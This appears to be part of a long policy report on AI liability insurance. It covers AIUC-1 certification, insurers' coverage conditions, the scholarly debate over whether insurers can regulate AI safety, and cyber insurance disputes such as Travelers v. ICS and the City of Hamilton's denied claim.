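The standard specifies when to test more exactly than what counts as passing. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, also from an earlier release, requires a report with the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs, but sets no maximum failure rate. If one refund agent made a single unauthorised payment in 1,000 attempts and another made 50, both could complete the quarterly test as long as each company recorded the result and followed up on it. A buyer or an underwriter would need the report to tell them apart.

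For copyright, AIUC-1 relies partly on vendors' promises. A company should document the protections its model vendor offers, and the standard lists indemnity clauses as an example of a main safeguard against infringement. That part of the standard does not require the company to show that it still qualifies for the indemnity. The marketing agency could file a copy of Microsoft's commitment as evidence even if its filter setting had already disqualified it from that protection.

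A certificate also applies only to a specific agent and set-up. Zeltser notes that the vendor decides which agent to submit for certification, and with which tools and data connections. A hospital that bought a certified scheduling agent and then connected it to patient records would be running a set-up the testers had not seen. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the system properly.

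If a company replaces the underlying model the day after a quarterly test, the next outside test could be three months away. The standard requires internal testing in between, but only for changes that call for formal review, and the company writes the list of those changes.

### Prices, questions and other policies

The other insurers publish less about what they want from customers, and some of it works through the price or the application form.

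| Insurer | What it asks for | Kind of requirement | Who the cover is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | AIUC-1 certificate | Condition of getting cover | Companies with AI agents |
| Munich Re | Expert review and the model's error rate | Condition of getting cover, then a pricing factor | AI suppliers and business users |
| Beazley | Answers about how the company governs AI | Questions on a form | Business customers |
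| AXA XL | No intentional or grossly negligent conduct | Condition, in effect | Mainly companies that develop and run their own models |
| Armilla | None reported | None reported | Companies exposed to errors by AI models |
| CFC | None reported | None reported | Buyers of seven of its existing products |

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, sells a product called aiSure that comes close to a performance guarantee. Munich Re's experts examine a model, and the policy's price depends on how often the model is wrong. The policy can pay the customer for a financial loss even if nobody sues. CSIS gives the example of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated before insuring it.

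Suppose a lender's tool handles 10,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 20 of them, at an average cost of $30,000 each, for an expected loss of $600,000. If the lender halved the errors, a fair premium would fall by about $300,000. Munich Re would not need to prescribe a method, because the lender could choose between better data, a second check by staff or a different model. This approach requires countable errors, so it suits mortgage screening better than an open-ended chatbot.

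CSIS describes Beazley's questions about governance as a condition of coverage, but that description makes clear only that applicants must answer them. A company that answers "no" to a question about human review might pay more, get less cover or be turned down, and it can't tell which from the question alone. Still, a finance director who sees the same question every year may decide that the company should have a better answer.

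AXA XL's endorsement extends its cyber policies to generative AI. It covers tampering with a model's training data, violations of the EU's AI Act and negligent failure to get permission to use someone's material. The Geneva Association notes that the endorsement excludes intentional and grossly negligent acts. This is a very loose condition, since it requires a company to avoid the worst conduct but not to adopt any particular safeguard.

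Armilla sells policies backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. The policies cover legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it makes up facts. They also cover some regulatory violations. To judge underperformance, someone must decide beforehand how well the model should perform. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Testudo Global, a source of the lawsuit figures that insurers cite, is another early seller of specialist AI cover.

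These accounts come from analysts and the insurers' own publicity. Much specialist insurance is sold as surplus lines, outside the ordinary state licensing system and mostly on forms that regulators do not receive, so a policy may contain conditions that these accounts omit.

#### Limits and gaps

According to CSIS, these products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per insured company. That would cover a $2 million claim against the marketing agency, but at most about 3% of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. The limits therefore matter most to large deployers with many customers. Small firms are more likely to be put off by the premium, which the Geneva Association expects to be prohibitive for some small and medium-sized businesses.

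Companies that deploy another company's model can lack cover for some claims. According to the Geneva Association, AXA XL's endorsement may not apply to businesses that simply use a service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI promises to cover such a business for copyright claims if it uses an eligible product and meets the terms. But if the business has an ISO exclusion on its general liability policy, it would have no cover for a defamation claim unless it bought specialist insurance.

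Some insurers do cover companies that deploy AI. Munich Re accepts business users as well as AI suppliers, and Relm Insurance and AiShelter sell policies for companies that adopt AI tools. It is unclear how many deployers have bought such coverage. The Geneva Association's survey measured demand but not purchases. Interest was highest among medium-sized and large businesses and in the technology sector, and was also strong in finance and manufacturing.

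### Regulating by refusal and by condition

According to CSIS, insurers have so far regulated AI mostly by withdrawing cover. An insurer that attaches CG 40 47 withdraws it both from a shop that tests its chatbot every week and from one that has never looked at the transcripts. Under the form, the careless shop can regain cover only by giving up generative AI.

Refusing coverage affects behaviour because the deployer then bears its own losses, which removes the moral hazard. An uninsured marketing agency, for example, has good reason to keep its $20,000 filter on if it knows the filter works, but an exclusion doesn't help it find that out.

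The incentive also weakens for firms that could not pay a large claim. The filter lowers the agency's yearly chance of a claim by two percentage points. If the agency would go bankrupt after losing $500,000, the filter saves its owners only $10,000 a year on average, half of what it costs. The owners would be better off switching it off, and the music publisher would bear most of the loss from any claim. A condition attached to affordable cover could keep the filter running, because the agency would want to protect the cover it had paid for and the insurer would have told it what was required.

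Insurers' refusal to cover AI can push cautious companies away from it altogether, as CSIS fears, but it is hard to predict how many would respond this way. A company that had been relying on silent coverage may not notice a new endorsement at renewal, and one that does notice may decide that the savings from a chatbot are worth the risk.

Insurers could use the optional exclusions to set conditions. An underwriter might offer to leave CG 40 47 off the kitchenware shop's policy if the shop had its chatbot tested for dangerous advice and kept the logs. McMullin expects policyholders to influence the use of exclusions when they negotiate renewals. A large retailer with a broker and several competing offers could probably negotiate such a deal, but a single shop would usually have to take the policy as written.

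## Three views on whether coverage conditions can set safety standards

Suppose an underwriter makes that offer, and the kitchenware shop agrees to test its chatbot every month in return for cover. Its customers may end up safer than if the shop had no insurance. Or the shop, knowing that the insurer will pay for its losses, may run a token test and stop reading the transcripts. Scholars have argued for more than a decade about which result to expect. They disagree about regulation by insurance, the claim that insurers can reduce harm as a regulator would, through prices, conditions and inspections.

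Some writers think insurers can set safety standards for AI through coverage conditions. Others expect insurers mainly to help companies avoid lawsuits, and a third group thinks private conditions will work only if a law backs them. Most of the writing on AI insurance is about the few companies that build the most powerful models, so parts of it need adjusting before they apply to a shop or a marketing agency.

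### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue set out the general case in *Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 law review article that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also published in condensed form. They argue that agencies often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they oversee and don't pay their staff by results, while courts learn only what the parties to a lawsuit tell them. Insurers, by contrast, have to collect information about their customers to set premiums, and they lose money when they get it wrong.

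Insurers can also profit from safety. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have spent on any claim that a precaution prevents. Cheap precautions help it win customers from rivals. Suppose a $1,000 fix to a chatbot prevents $5,000 a year in expected claims. An insurer can require the fix and cut the premium by $3,000, leaving itself and the customer each $2,000 better off.

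A shop knows whether it tests its chatbot, but probably not how much the testing lowers its chance of a claim. An insurer with thousands of such customers could work that out and tell them. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to examine landfills, and product liability insurers that review designs and warnings. They also discuss precautions that help people other than the buyer, such as Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack discourages car theft in general, so individual drivers have too little reason to buy it. Car insurers gain whenever thefts fall, and they often gave a 20% discount to drivers who installed it. An insurer of many deployers would have a similar reason to pass on what it learned from one company's accident to its other customers.

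Another argument is that insurers can update their requirements faster than governments can. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, predict that government rules for AI will be either too broad or soon out of date. An insurer can change its conditions at each yearly renewal without a vote. Trout and colleagues, in the coalition report, think even a yearly review is too slow for AI agents and want insurers to keep testing agents during the policy. They estimate that developers take about eight months to go from building an agent to learning from its use, compared with ten years for a car and fifty for a nuclear power plant.

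The coalition also thinks insurers are better judges of safety than ordinary auditors. By some estimates, more than 500 UK firms sell checks on AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. Insurers have a stronger incentive to judge correctly because they pay for injuries caused by the chatbots they cover, while an auditor that passes a dangerous chatbot may lose only some reputation.

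Trout, Dattani and Kvist add that once business customers demand insurance from a small AI vendor, the vendor must adopt whatever safeguards its insurer requires. They treat Microsoft's copyright promise as a kind of insurance and note that OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar promises within months. The example supports only half of their argument, because competition spread the promises much faster than the safeguards. The conditions vendors attach still range from Microsoft's detailed list to Anthropic's contract, which names no filter.

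### The net regulatory effect

Insurance can make companies less careful, an effect called moral hazard, so an insurer's safety measures may be correcting a problem that insurance created. Trout therefore compares insured companies with the same companies in a world without insurance, where their only reasons to take care are lawsuits, competition and self-interest. The net regulatory effect is the harm that the insurer's measures prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds. If it is positive, insurance has made people safer overall.

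In this example, there are 100 copies of the marketing agency. Each has a 3% yearly chance of causing a music publisher a $2 million loss, or 1% if it runs its $20,000 copyright filter. Clients insist that every agency buy full cover. The insurer makes the filter a condition of cover, and 90 agencies comply. In one version of the example, all 100 agencies could pay a $2 million claim themselves. In the other, only 40 could, and the other 60 would each go bankrupt after losing $500,000.

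| Average harm per year | All 100 agencies could pay | Only 40 could pay |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2.0 million | $4.4 million |
| Insurance without the condition | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Insurance with the condition | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Harm that moral hazard adds | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Harm that the condition prevents | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Net regulatory effect | −$0.4 million | +$2.0 million |

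The insurer does the same thing in both versions. When every agency can pay, all of them would have run the filter without insurance, so the condition only undoes most of the harm insurance did. When 60 agencies can't pay, those 60 would have left the filter off, because running it would save their owners only $10,000 a year. The condition gets at least 50 of them to turn it on. In the richer group, all 100 agencies must run the filter for the condition just to break even, while in the poorer group it does some good once 41 do.

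The high compliance rate therefore means little unless we know how careless the companies would have been without insurance. Trout lists several reasons, besides a lack of money, why they might be careless. Founders can be overconfident, and people neglect rare disasters. A company racing for market share may skimp on safety, and it may not bother with safety research that its competitors could copy. Insurers can correct some of these failings because they don't share them. For example, an insurer doesn't care which of its customers gains the most market share.

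Trout does not estimate the size of the effect for AI. The method shows where to look for an estimate, and it leads him to some conclusions that are unhelpful to his own side.

### Where Trout expects little effect

Insurance changes a company's behavior less when the people at risk are its own customers. A retailer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice will lose business whether or not anyone sues, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Insurance may make the retailer less worried about lawsuits, and coverage conditions may make it more careful, but the risk of losing customers also influences what it does. Trout makes an exception for dangers that customers can't see, where an insurer can help by certifying which products are safe.

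The customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled and the shopper with the exploding jar belong to this group. The rival shop that the chatbot defamed and the music publisher do not. They have no purchases to withdraw, so protecting them depends more on the law. Trout gives copied text as an example of harm to outsiders, so the vendors' copyright conditions address a kind of harm that insurance-like terms may help reduce. However, Trout expects the largest effect on rare disasters that cost outsiders more than $100 million, which few deployers could cause.

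He also concedes that insurers can do little about deliberate misuse. Deductibles and required precautions give policyholders a reason to behave better, but they don't change a criminal's motives. Cover can also attract crime, since a kidnapper who knows that a victim has ransom insurance can expect to be paid. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) concludes that insurers' standard tools, including mandatory precautions, are poorly suited to this problem.

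The concession may be slightly too broad for AI deployers. A $50 limit on each refund won't stop a fraudster from trying to trick a refund agent, but it caps the loss from each successful trick. The limit may also send the fraudster to another shop, so an insurer that covered both shops would gain little unless it imposed the limit on both.

Customer size also matters because an inspection costs about the same however much is at stake, so insurers put most of their effort into large policies. Suppose a proper test of a chatbot costs $10,000 and cuts expected claims by a fifth. It would save $40,000 for a national retailer with $200,000 a year in expected claims, but only $1,000 for a shop with $5,000. For the shop, even a test that prevented every claim would cost more than it saved. The coalition proposes making checks cheaper through common standards and usage data from the companies that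 supply the models. Cloud providers already share such data with cyber insurers, which has made smaller policies profitable.

### Why sceptics expect no reduction in harm

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt the claim that insurance reduces harm, which they call the "regulation thesis". Trout reports that they see even a deductible as just a part of the loss that the insurer declined to cover, rather than a tool for making policyholders careful. The example of the agencies that could all pay their own claims illustrates the wider objection, because the filter condition there prevented only harm that insurance had caused.

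Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition puts insurers that invest in safety at a disadvantage. If one insurer spends $50,000 teaching a retailer to test its chatbot properly, a rival that spent nothing can then offer the safer retailer a lower premium.

Cyber insurance is the sceptics' main example. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand it, in the hope that insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it has done little to strengthen its customers' security. They expect AI insurance to follow the same course. Trout, who did his research before he joined AIUC, replied to them in January 2026.

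#### Too little loss data

Until recently, US companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other cyber incidents, and most kept quiet about the rest. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think AI risk will be even harder for insurers to assess. Companies have few duties to report AI failures, and a victim may never learn that AI played a part. For example, a company and its insurer might never know that an attacker had used a model to find the flaw in the company's software.

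Trout replies that every new risk starts without a loss record. An insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which is impossible with a nuclear reactor. It also already knows roughly what a copyright suit costs. The coalition adds that companies could share much of this data safely, because a list of chatbot errors is of little use to a hacker.

The coalition also reports AIUC's attempt to measure the trend. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The report warns that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, a caveat that somewhat supports the sceptics.

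Testing also measures only part of an insurer's risk. Suppose testers find that the kitchenware shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. At 50,000 conversations a year, the insurer can expect five dangerous answers annually. If one in ten leads to a claim, the shop will face a claim every two years on average, but if one in a thousand does, it will face one every 200 years. The test doesn't measure how often dangerous answers lead to claims, so the insurer can't set a price from it alone.

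An insurer may be able to justify a coverage condition even when it can't price the risk. If a filter cuts the number of dangerous answers from five to one and costs little, the insurer can reasonably require it without knowing what each answer will cost. Much of the sceptics' case is about pricing, so it counts for less against conditions.

#### Weak checks on customers

An insurer that imposes a condition has to check that customers meet it. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers learn so little this way, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, that most of them set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improves its security then pays the same as before. An insurer that asked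 harder questions would risk losing customers to one that didn't.

Trout's reply relies on the continuous scanning that cyber insurers have begun to use. The two sides seem to disagree about how common scanning is, since Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that many insurers still used questionnaires. Neither side gives the share of the market that uses it.

Trout also defends crude premiums, arguing that if they rise with the size of a company's AI business, they at least discourage reckless growth. The kitchenware shop would then pay more as its chatbot got busier, but making the chatbot safer wouldn't lower its premium. The policy's conditions would have to bring about any safety improvements, and Trout does want insurers to require a safety standard before they issue a policy.

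#### No agreement on safeguards

Even with good checks, an insurer has to know what to require. Cyber insurers often demand encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, but Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers lack good evidence about which of these work best. Their claims files don't always supply it. The lawyers they hire to oversee incident investigations sometimes leave out which safeguards were missing, because a claimant could use that information. For AI, the sceptics see agreement only on broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red teaming.

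Trout points out that cyber insurers eventually converged on multi-factor authentication and on software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. So a fast-changing technology can still have durable safeguards. The coalition wants insurers to pool their claims and incident data to find equivalent safeguards for AI.

One figure in the sceptics' article shows how pooling could help. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system had no access controls on their AI. That figure alone gives an insurer little reason to demand access controls, because if the other companies lacked them just as often, the missing controls don't explain who suffered a breach. An insurer that recorded every customer's safeguards at the start of the policy, not only after a claim, could compare the two groups.

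#### Losses that arrive together

Cyber insurers fear a single attack on a cloud provider or operating system that harms thousands of customers at once. Many exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and they strictly limit how much cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, since most deployers rely on a few models. Some companies may then ignore such disasters because no insurer is pressing them to prepare.

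Trout, by contrast, thinks insurers are most useful against rare disasters, provided they carry enough of the risk to fear it. His model is nuclear insurers. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be about right, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. But he agrees that insurers won't cover AI catastrophes voluntarily.

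The coalition even advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that deployers suffer when an outside model provider fails. Under its plan, the kitchenware shop's insurer would therefore have little reason to ask whether the shop has a backup in case its chatbot's provider fails.

#### Fewer lawsuits without less harm

The sceptics' most serious charge is that insurers can save money without making anyone safer. A liability insurer pays for successful claims, so it gains as much from weakening a claim as from preventing an injury. Suppose the kitchenware shop's insurer is considering two conditions. One requires staff to read the chatbot's transcripts every week and correct dangerous advice. The other requires the shop to delete transcripts after 30 days, so that an injured customer has less evidence. The second is cheaper but protects only the shop and the insurer.

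Something like this has happened in cyber insurance. After some attacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, in case a claimant obtained them. This gave the company less chance to learn from its mistakes.

Trout accepts this and says only a change in policy can fix it. He favours laws that force companies to disclose incidents and safeguards, and clearer rules on who is liable. For AI catastrophes, he would make the responsible company pay whether or not it was negligent, so an insurer would gain nothing by hiding evidence of negligence. This wouldn't apply to an ordinary claim against a shop over its chatbot, where evidence of negligence could still decide the case.

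#### What the sceptics leave standing

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are public and easy to count. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated, and they cite cyber insurance as a thriving business. So Abraham, at least, accepts that insurers will sell the cover but doubts that they will reduce harm.

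Schwarcz and Wolff want governments, rather than insurers, to require companies to report AI harms and to carry out tests and audits. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. But a regulator, unlike an insurer, can order every company to report, and the reports would also help insurers. The sceptics complain that Congress did not require such reports for cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's first data breach law.

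### Conditions with public authority behind them

A coverage condition can bind only a company that wants the coverage. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a policy proposal, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A company has little to insure against if the law doesn't hold it responsible.

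The problem remains when the company is liable but can't pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. An uninsured agency that would go bankrupt after losing $500,000 loses an average of $15,000 a year with its filter off, and the music publisher bears the other $45,000. Full coverage at a fair price would cost the agency $20,000 a year with the filter on, and running the filter would cost another $20,000. It would pay $40,000 to avoid an average loss of $15,000. Unless a client insists on insurance, the agency does better without it, and then no insurer can require it to run the filter.

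Now suppose the law requires $2 million of cover. The agency would pay $60,000 for a policy without the filter, or $40,000 for a policy and the filter together, so it turns the filter on. If the law required only $500,000 of cover, the filter would cut the fair premium from $15,000 to $5,000, a saving smaller than the cost of the filter. With these numbers, the lower premium covers the cost of the filter only if the law requires more than $1 million. A smaller requirement could still work if every insurer made the filter a condition, but if even one sold cover without it, the agency could buy from that insurer instead.

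In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, while the insurers would assess the AI systems and write the safety conditions. Weil prefers this to having developers choose and pay their own independent verification organizations, because a verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that is lenient with a dangerous developer later has to pay the claims.

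The same logic limits the proposal, because a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer can pay. Beyond that point, an insurer is no more cautious than an auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

CSIS puts more weight on information. It argues that in earlier markets, such as cars and workers' compensation, insurers eventually offered coverage in exchange for better practices. CSIS would help AI insurers do the same with a federal database of AI incidents, a working group of federal and state officials on exclusions, government support for catastrophic losses, and licensed verification organizations. Weil warns against something close to that last measure. CSIS and Weil agree that private conditions need public help, but they disagree about who should do the checking.

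Neither proposal would get the agency to use the filter without part of the other. With better data and verification, going without insurance would still cost the agency less. A duty to insure wouldn't make it use the filter if insurers couldn't tell whether the filter was on.

Trout also favours a mandate, because he expects that without government intervention AI companies won't buy cover for catastrophes and insurers won't offer it. His version would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover against specified disasters. None could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company and so is unlikely to challenge it. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at 6% to 10% of that sum a year, but he expects available cover to run out well before $2 billion. He would encourage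 the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or have the government push insurers into a joint pool.

He contrasts this with a mandate that would require many developers and downstream deployers to carry modest cover for ordinary harms. He predicts that insurers would compete for those policies, and that some would charge too little to gain customers and data. Most would wait for claims before working out how to prevent them. He thinks this version would do little, if anything, for public welfare. Although he is one of the leading advocates of regulation by insurance, his conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes that coverage conditions will govern ordinary deployers.

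A mandate could also give insurers a reason to lobby against wider liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push in the other direction, and he cites a study that found the insurance lobby had surprisingly little influence on the major US liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Four points of dispute

These writers often draw on the same industries but reach different conclusions. Much of their disagreement depends on four questions that evidence could answer.

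One question is whether companies that break a condition lose their payout. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend the practice of accepting customers' answers at first and investigating only those who later make a claim. This saves money and still discourages lies if insurers refuse to pay liars. Sceptics have reason to doubt that insurers will refuse, since those that fear losing customers over a long questionnaire may also hesitate to refuse their claims. A mandate complicates refusal, because refusing a judgment-proof company's claim can leave the injured person with nothing. Settling this would require counting the claims in which the deployer had broken a condition, and finding the share in which the insurer or vendor refused to pay and could defend the refusal in court. For the marketing agency's filter, a share above one in three would be enough.

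The views also differ on whether coverage terms reduced harm in earlier industries. Trout cites nuclear power and car safety as evidence that they did, and Schwarcz and Wolff cite cyber insurance as evidence against. But Trout admits that few studies can separate the effect of insurance from the kind of customer who buys it, since cautious people may buy more. A convincing study would follow similar companies with and without conditional cover and count injuries and losses rather than claims, because a company can lower its claims by deleting its records.

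The dispute over whose interests the conditions serve is about harm that never reaches an insurer. If a chatbot gives bad advice to thousands of people who each lose $20, hardly anyone will sue, so the insurer gains almost nothing by preventing the harm. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not accountable to voters and have no duty to consider the public interest beyond their own losses, but replies that comprehensive federal rules have often been politically impossible or outdated by the time they took effect. A list of real conditions, with a test of how each one affects people outside the contract, would be useful evidence. Conditions that cut payouts without reducing the danger, such as transcript deletion, would support the sceptics.

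Finally, the views differ on who can see the conditions. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe an insurer that coaches its customers, so they largely assume that policyholders know what is required. The sceptics' account of cyber insurance suggests that policyholders may not know, since even the victim of an attack may not see the investigators' findings. A researcher could check who can see the conditions by asking a sample of deployers, before any claim, to produce the current wording of the conditions on their AI cover, and then asking the state regulator for the same text.

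## What a deployer loses by breaking a condition

Whether a deployer loses its payout for breaking a condition depends partly on how the insurer or vendor worded the requirement in the contract. A company that doesn't test its chatbot, for example, can lose one claim under one wording and its whole policy under another.

### Four legal forms

A single policy can contain several forms. In 2013 Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA, sold a cyber policy to Cottage Health System, which runs hospitals in Southern California. The two later had a dispute over a data breach, and Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) reproduces the policy's wording.

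| Form | Columbia's version | Usual effect of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| False answer on the application | The policy is void if a false answer was meant to deceive or materially affected the risk | The insurer can undo the whole policy from its first day |
| Warranty | Cottage promises to maintain every control named in its application | Traditionally, cover ends at the moment of breach |
| Condition precedent | Cottage must follow the listed practices before Columbia owes anything | The insurer can refuse the claim |
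| Exclusion for poor practice | No cover for a loss "in any way involving" a failure to maintain the controls | The insurer can refuse losses linked to the failure |

Suppose the kitchenware shop's insurer asks on its application form whether staff test the chatbot every month. The shop ticks "yes", although nobody has ever tested it. The insurer can ask a court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. If the court agrees, the insurer returns the premium and owes nothing, even for claims unrelated to the chatbot, such as one from a customer who slipped on a wet floor.

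If the shop was testing every month when it applied and stopped in June, its answer was true, and the insurer normally has no ground to rescind. The insurer needs a term about later conduct, such as a warranty. Under the old English rule, which influenced American law, a policyholder had to comply with a warranty exactly, whether or not it mattered to the risk. A shop that missed its February test and caught up in March could lose its cover for an injury in July.

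A condition precedent is something the policyholder must do before the insurer has to pay. If the shop had to submit the chatbot's transcripts with each claim and the May transcripts were missing, it would lose cover for the May claim but keep it for a later claim with complete transcripts. Columbia's policy combines a condition precedent with a warranty, since Cottage "warrants, as a condition precedent to coverage", that it will follow the listed practices.

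An exclusion for poor practice depends on the policyholder's conduct, so despite its name it works as a coverage condition. It is usually the mildest kind, because breaking it leaves the rest of the policy in force. Columbia's version also made an exception for employees who bypassed a control through negligence, or deliberately but without permission. Under that wording, the marketing agency might keep its cover if a careless engineer had switched its copyright filter to annotation. Microsoft's copyright promise has no such exception.

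### Breaches that had nothing to do with the loss

In the United States, state law governs most insurance contracts, and the rules differ by state. Illinois lets an insurer rescind a policy over a false statement only if the applicant meant to deceive or the statement materially affected the risk. In New York, a broken warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of the kind of loss the policy covers. Nebraska goes further and requires the breach to have existed at the time of the loss and contributed to it. California lets an insurer rescind a policy over the breach of a material warranty.

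The United Kingdom replaced much of its old insurance law with the Insurance Act 2015, which took effect in August 2016. A broken warranty now suspends cover, which normally resumes once the policyholder fixes the breach. Under section 11, an insurer can't refuse a claim because the policyholder breached a term meant to reduce a particular kind of loss, if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred.

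The difference matters for the agency with the disabled jailbreak filter, whose own copywriter made an innocent request and received song lyrics. Under a British insurance policy that required the filter, the agency could argue that the insurer must pay because a tool for stopping manipulative users had no bearing on this request. A New York insurer would have a better argument, because the test there concerns the kind of loss rather than this particular loss, and some users do jailbreak models to extract protected text. Neither law would help the agency against Microsoft or OpenAI, because a vendor's indemnity is ordinarily not an insurance contract.

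Section 11 does not require the insurer to prove that the breach caused the loss. If the kitchenware shop had promised to read its transcripts weekly and had not, the insurer could refuse the claim over the exploding jar because reading them could have caught the bad advice, even if staff would probably have missed it.

The British Act also softens the penalty for a wrong answer that was neither deliberate nor reckless. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the payment in proportion. Suppose the shop paid £6,000 for its policy and would have paid £10,000 had it admitted that nobody tested the chatbot. On a £500,000 claim, the insurer could pay only £300,000. A business and its insurer can agree to terms less generous to the business than most of these rules, if the insurer makes the disadvantage clear beforehand.

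### Three disputes over cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have used security conditions longer than AI insurers have, so their disputes are the closest guide to what happens when a deployer breaks one.

#### Travelers and International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for a cyber insurance policy in March 2022. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), ICS's chief executive and a person responsible for its network security signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. The statement mattered because hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, an attack ICS had disclosed to Travelers.

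Travelers issued the policy, which was for $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). In May, within weeks of the policy's start date, ransomware hit ICS. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used the second login step to protect only its firewall, not the server. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

ICS gave in the next month, and both sides agreed that the policy was void from the start and that "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity" under it (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered the order on August 30 (National Law Review). No judge had to decide whether the answer was false or how much it mattered. ICS used multi-factor authentication somewhere, and a manager who knew only that could have signed in good faith.

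#### Columbia Casualty and Cottage Health

When Cottage applied for coverage, it filled in a "Risk Control Self Assessment". On the form, it said it checked for security patches at least weekly, replaced factory default settings, reassessed threats at least yearly, and audited outside firms that held sensitive data. For about eight weeks in late 2013, the records of some 32,500 patients were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued, and the case settled for $4.125 million.

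Columbia alleged that a server still had a factory setting that allowed anonymous access, which let Google's search engine pick up the records. It also alleged that some of Cottage's software was too old to receive patches, that the hospitals had no vulnerability scanner, and that they reviewed their security policies once every three years. The outside firm, INSYNC, had neither the money nor the insurance to contribute to the settlement, although Cottage had said it required such firms to have one or the other.

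Columbia funded the settlement but reserved the right to claim the money back. It also spent more than $168,000 on Cottage's defence and $860,000 on responding to the breach, so it sought over $5.1 million in total. Its first suit, Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2015), relied on the exclusion and on Cottage's breach of the policy's conditions. A judge dismissed it that July because the policy required mediation or arbitration first, which left open whether the exclusion was acceptable (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in 2016, this time also asking to rescind the policy.

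The federal court then paused that suit in favour of a parallel state court case, and Columbia appealed (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). According to Law360's *4 Key Cybersecurity Insurance Cases To Watch* (2017), a trial was expected in Santa Barbara that autumn, and the case was the first in which a court was asked to interpret such security requirements. In September, Mealey's (2017) reported that Columbia was still arguing its appeal. No ruling on the exclusion seems to have followed.

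In November 2017, before that question was answered, California's attorney general announced a settlement under which Cottage would pay a $2 million penalty and improve its data security, according to Advisen, a firm that collects data on cyber losses.

#### The City of Hamilton

Hamilton, Ontario, lost about 80% of its computer network to ransomware in February 2024 and spent 18.3 million Canadian dollars on its response and recovery. Its cyber policy did not cover breaches whose root cause was a lack of multi-factor authentication, which the city had not fully introduced, so the insurer refused to pay. The refused claim was for C$5 million, according to CHCH, a local television station, so a full payout would still have left taxpayers with about C$13 million in costs.

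Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reported that Hamilton staff told councillors the insurer had asked for the control in late 2022. Councillor Brad Clark said the city had known in 2023 that it did not comply, and asked how the council could have found out if staff didn't tell them. Hamilton had an outside party review the insurer's denial of its claim and then decided not to sue. It has since improved its security and renewed its insurance.

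Hamilton's case is the most troubling of the three for anyone who wants coverage conditions to work as standards. The ICS and Cottage disputes concerned what the companies had said about themselves. Hamilton's condition was specific, and the city knew about it for at least a year before the attack. It still didn't comply, even though it stood to lose millions.

### The lack of an AI precedent

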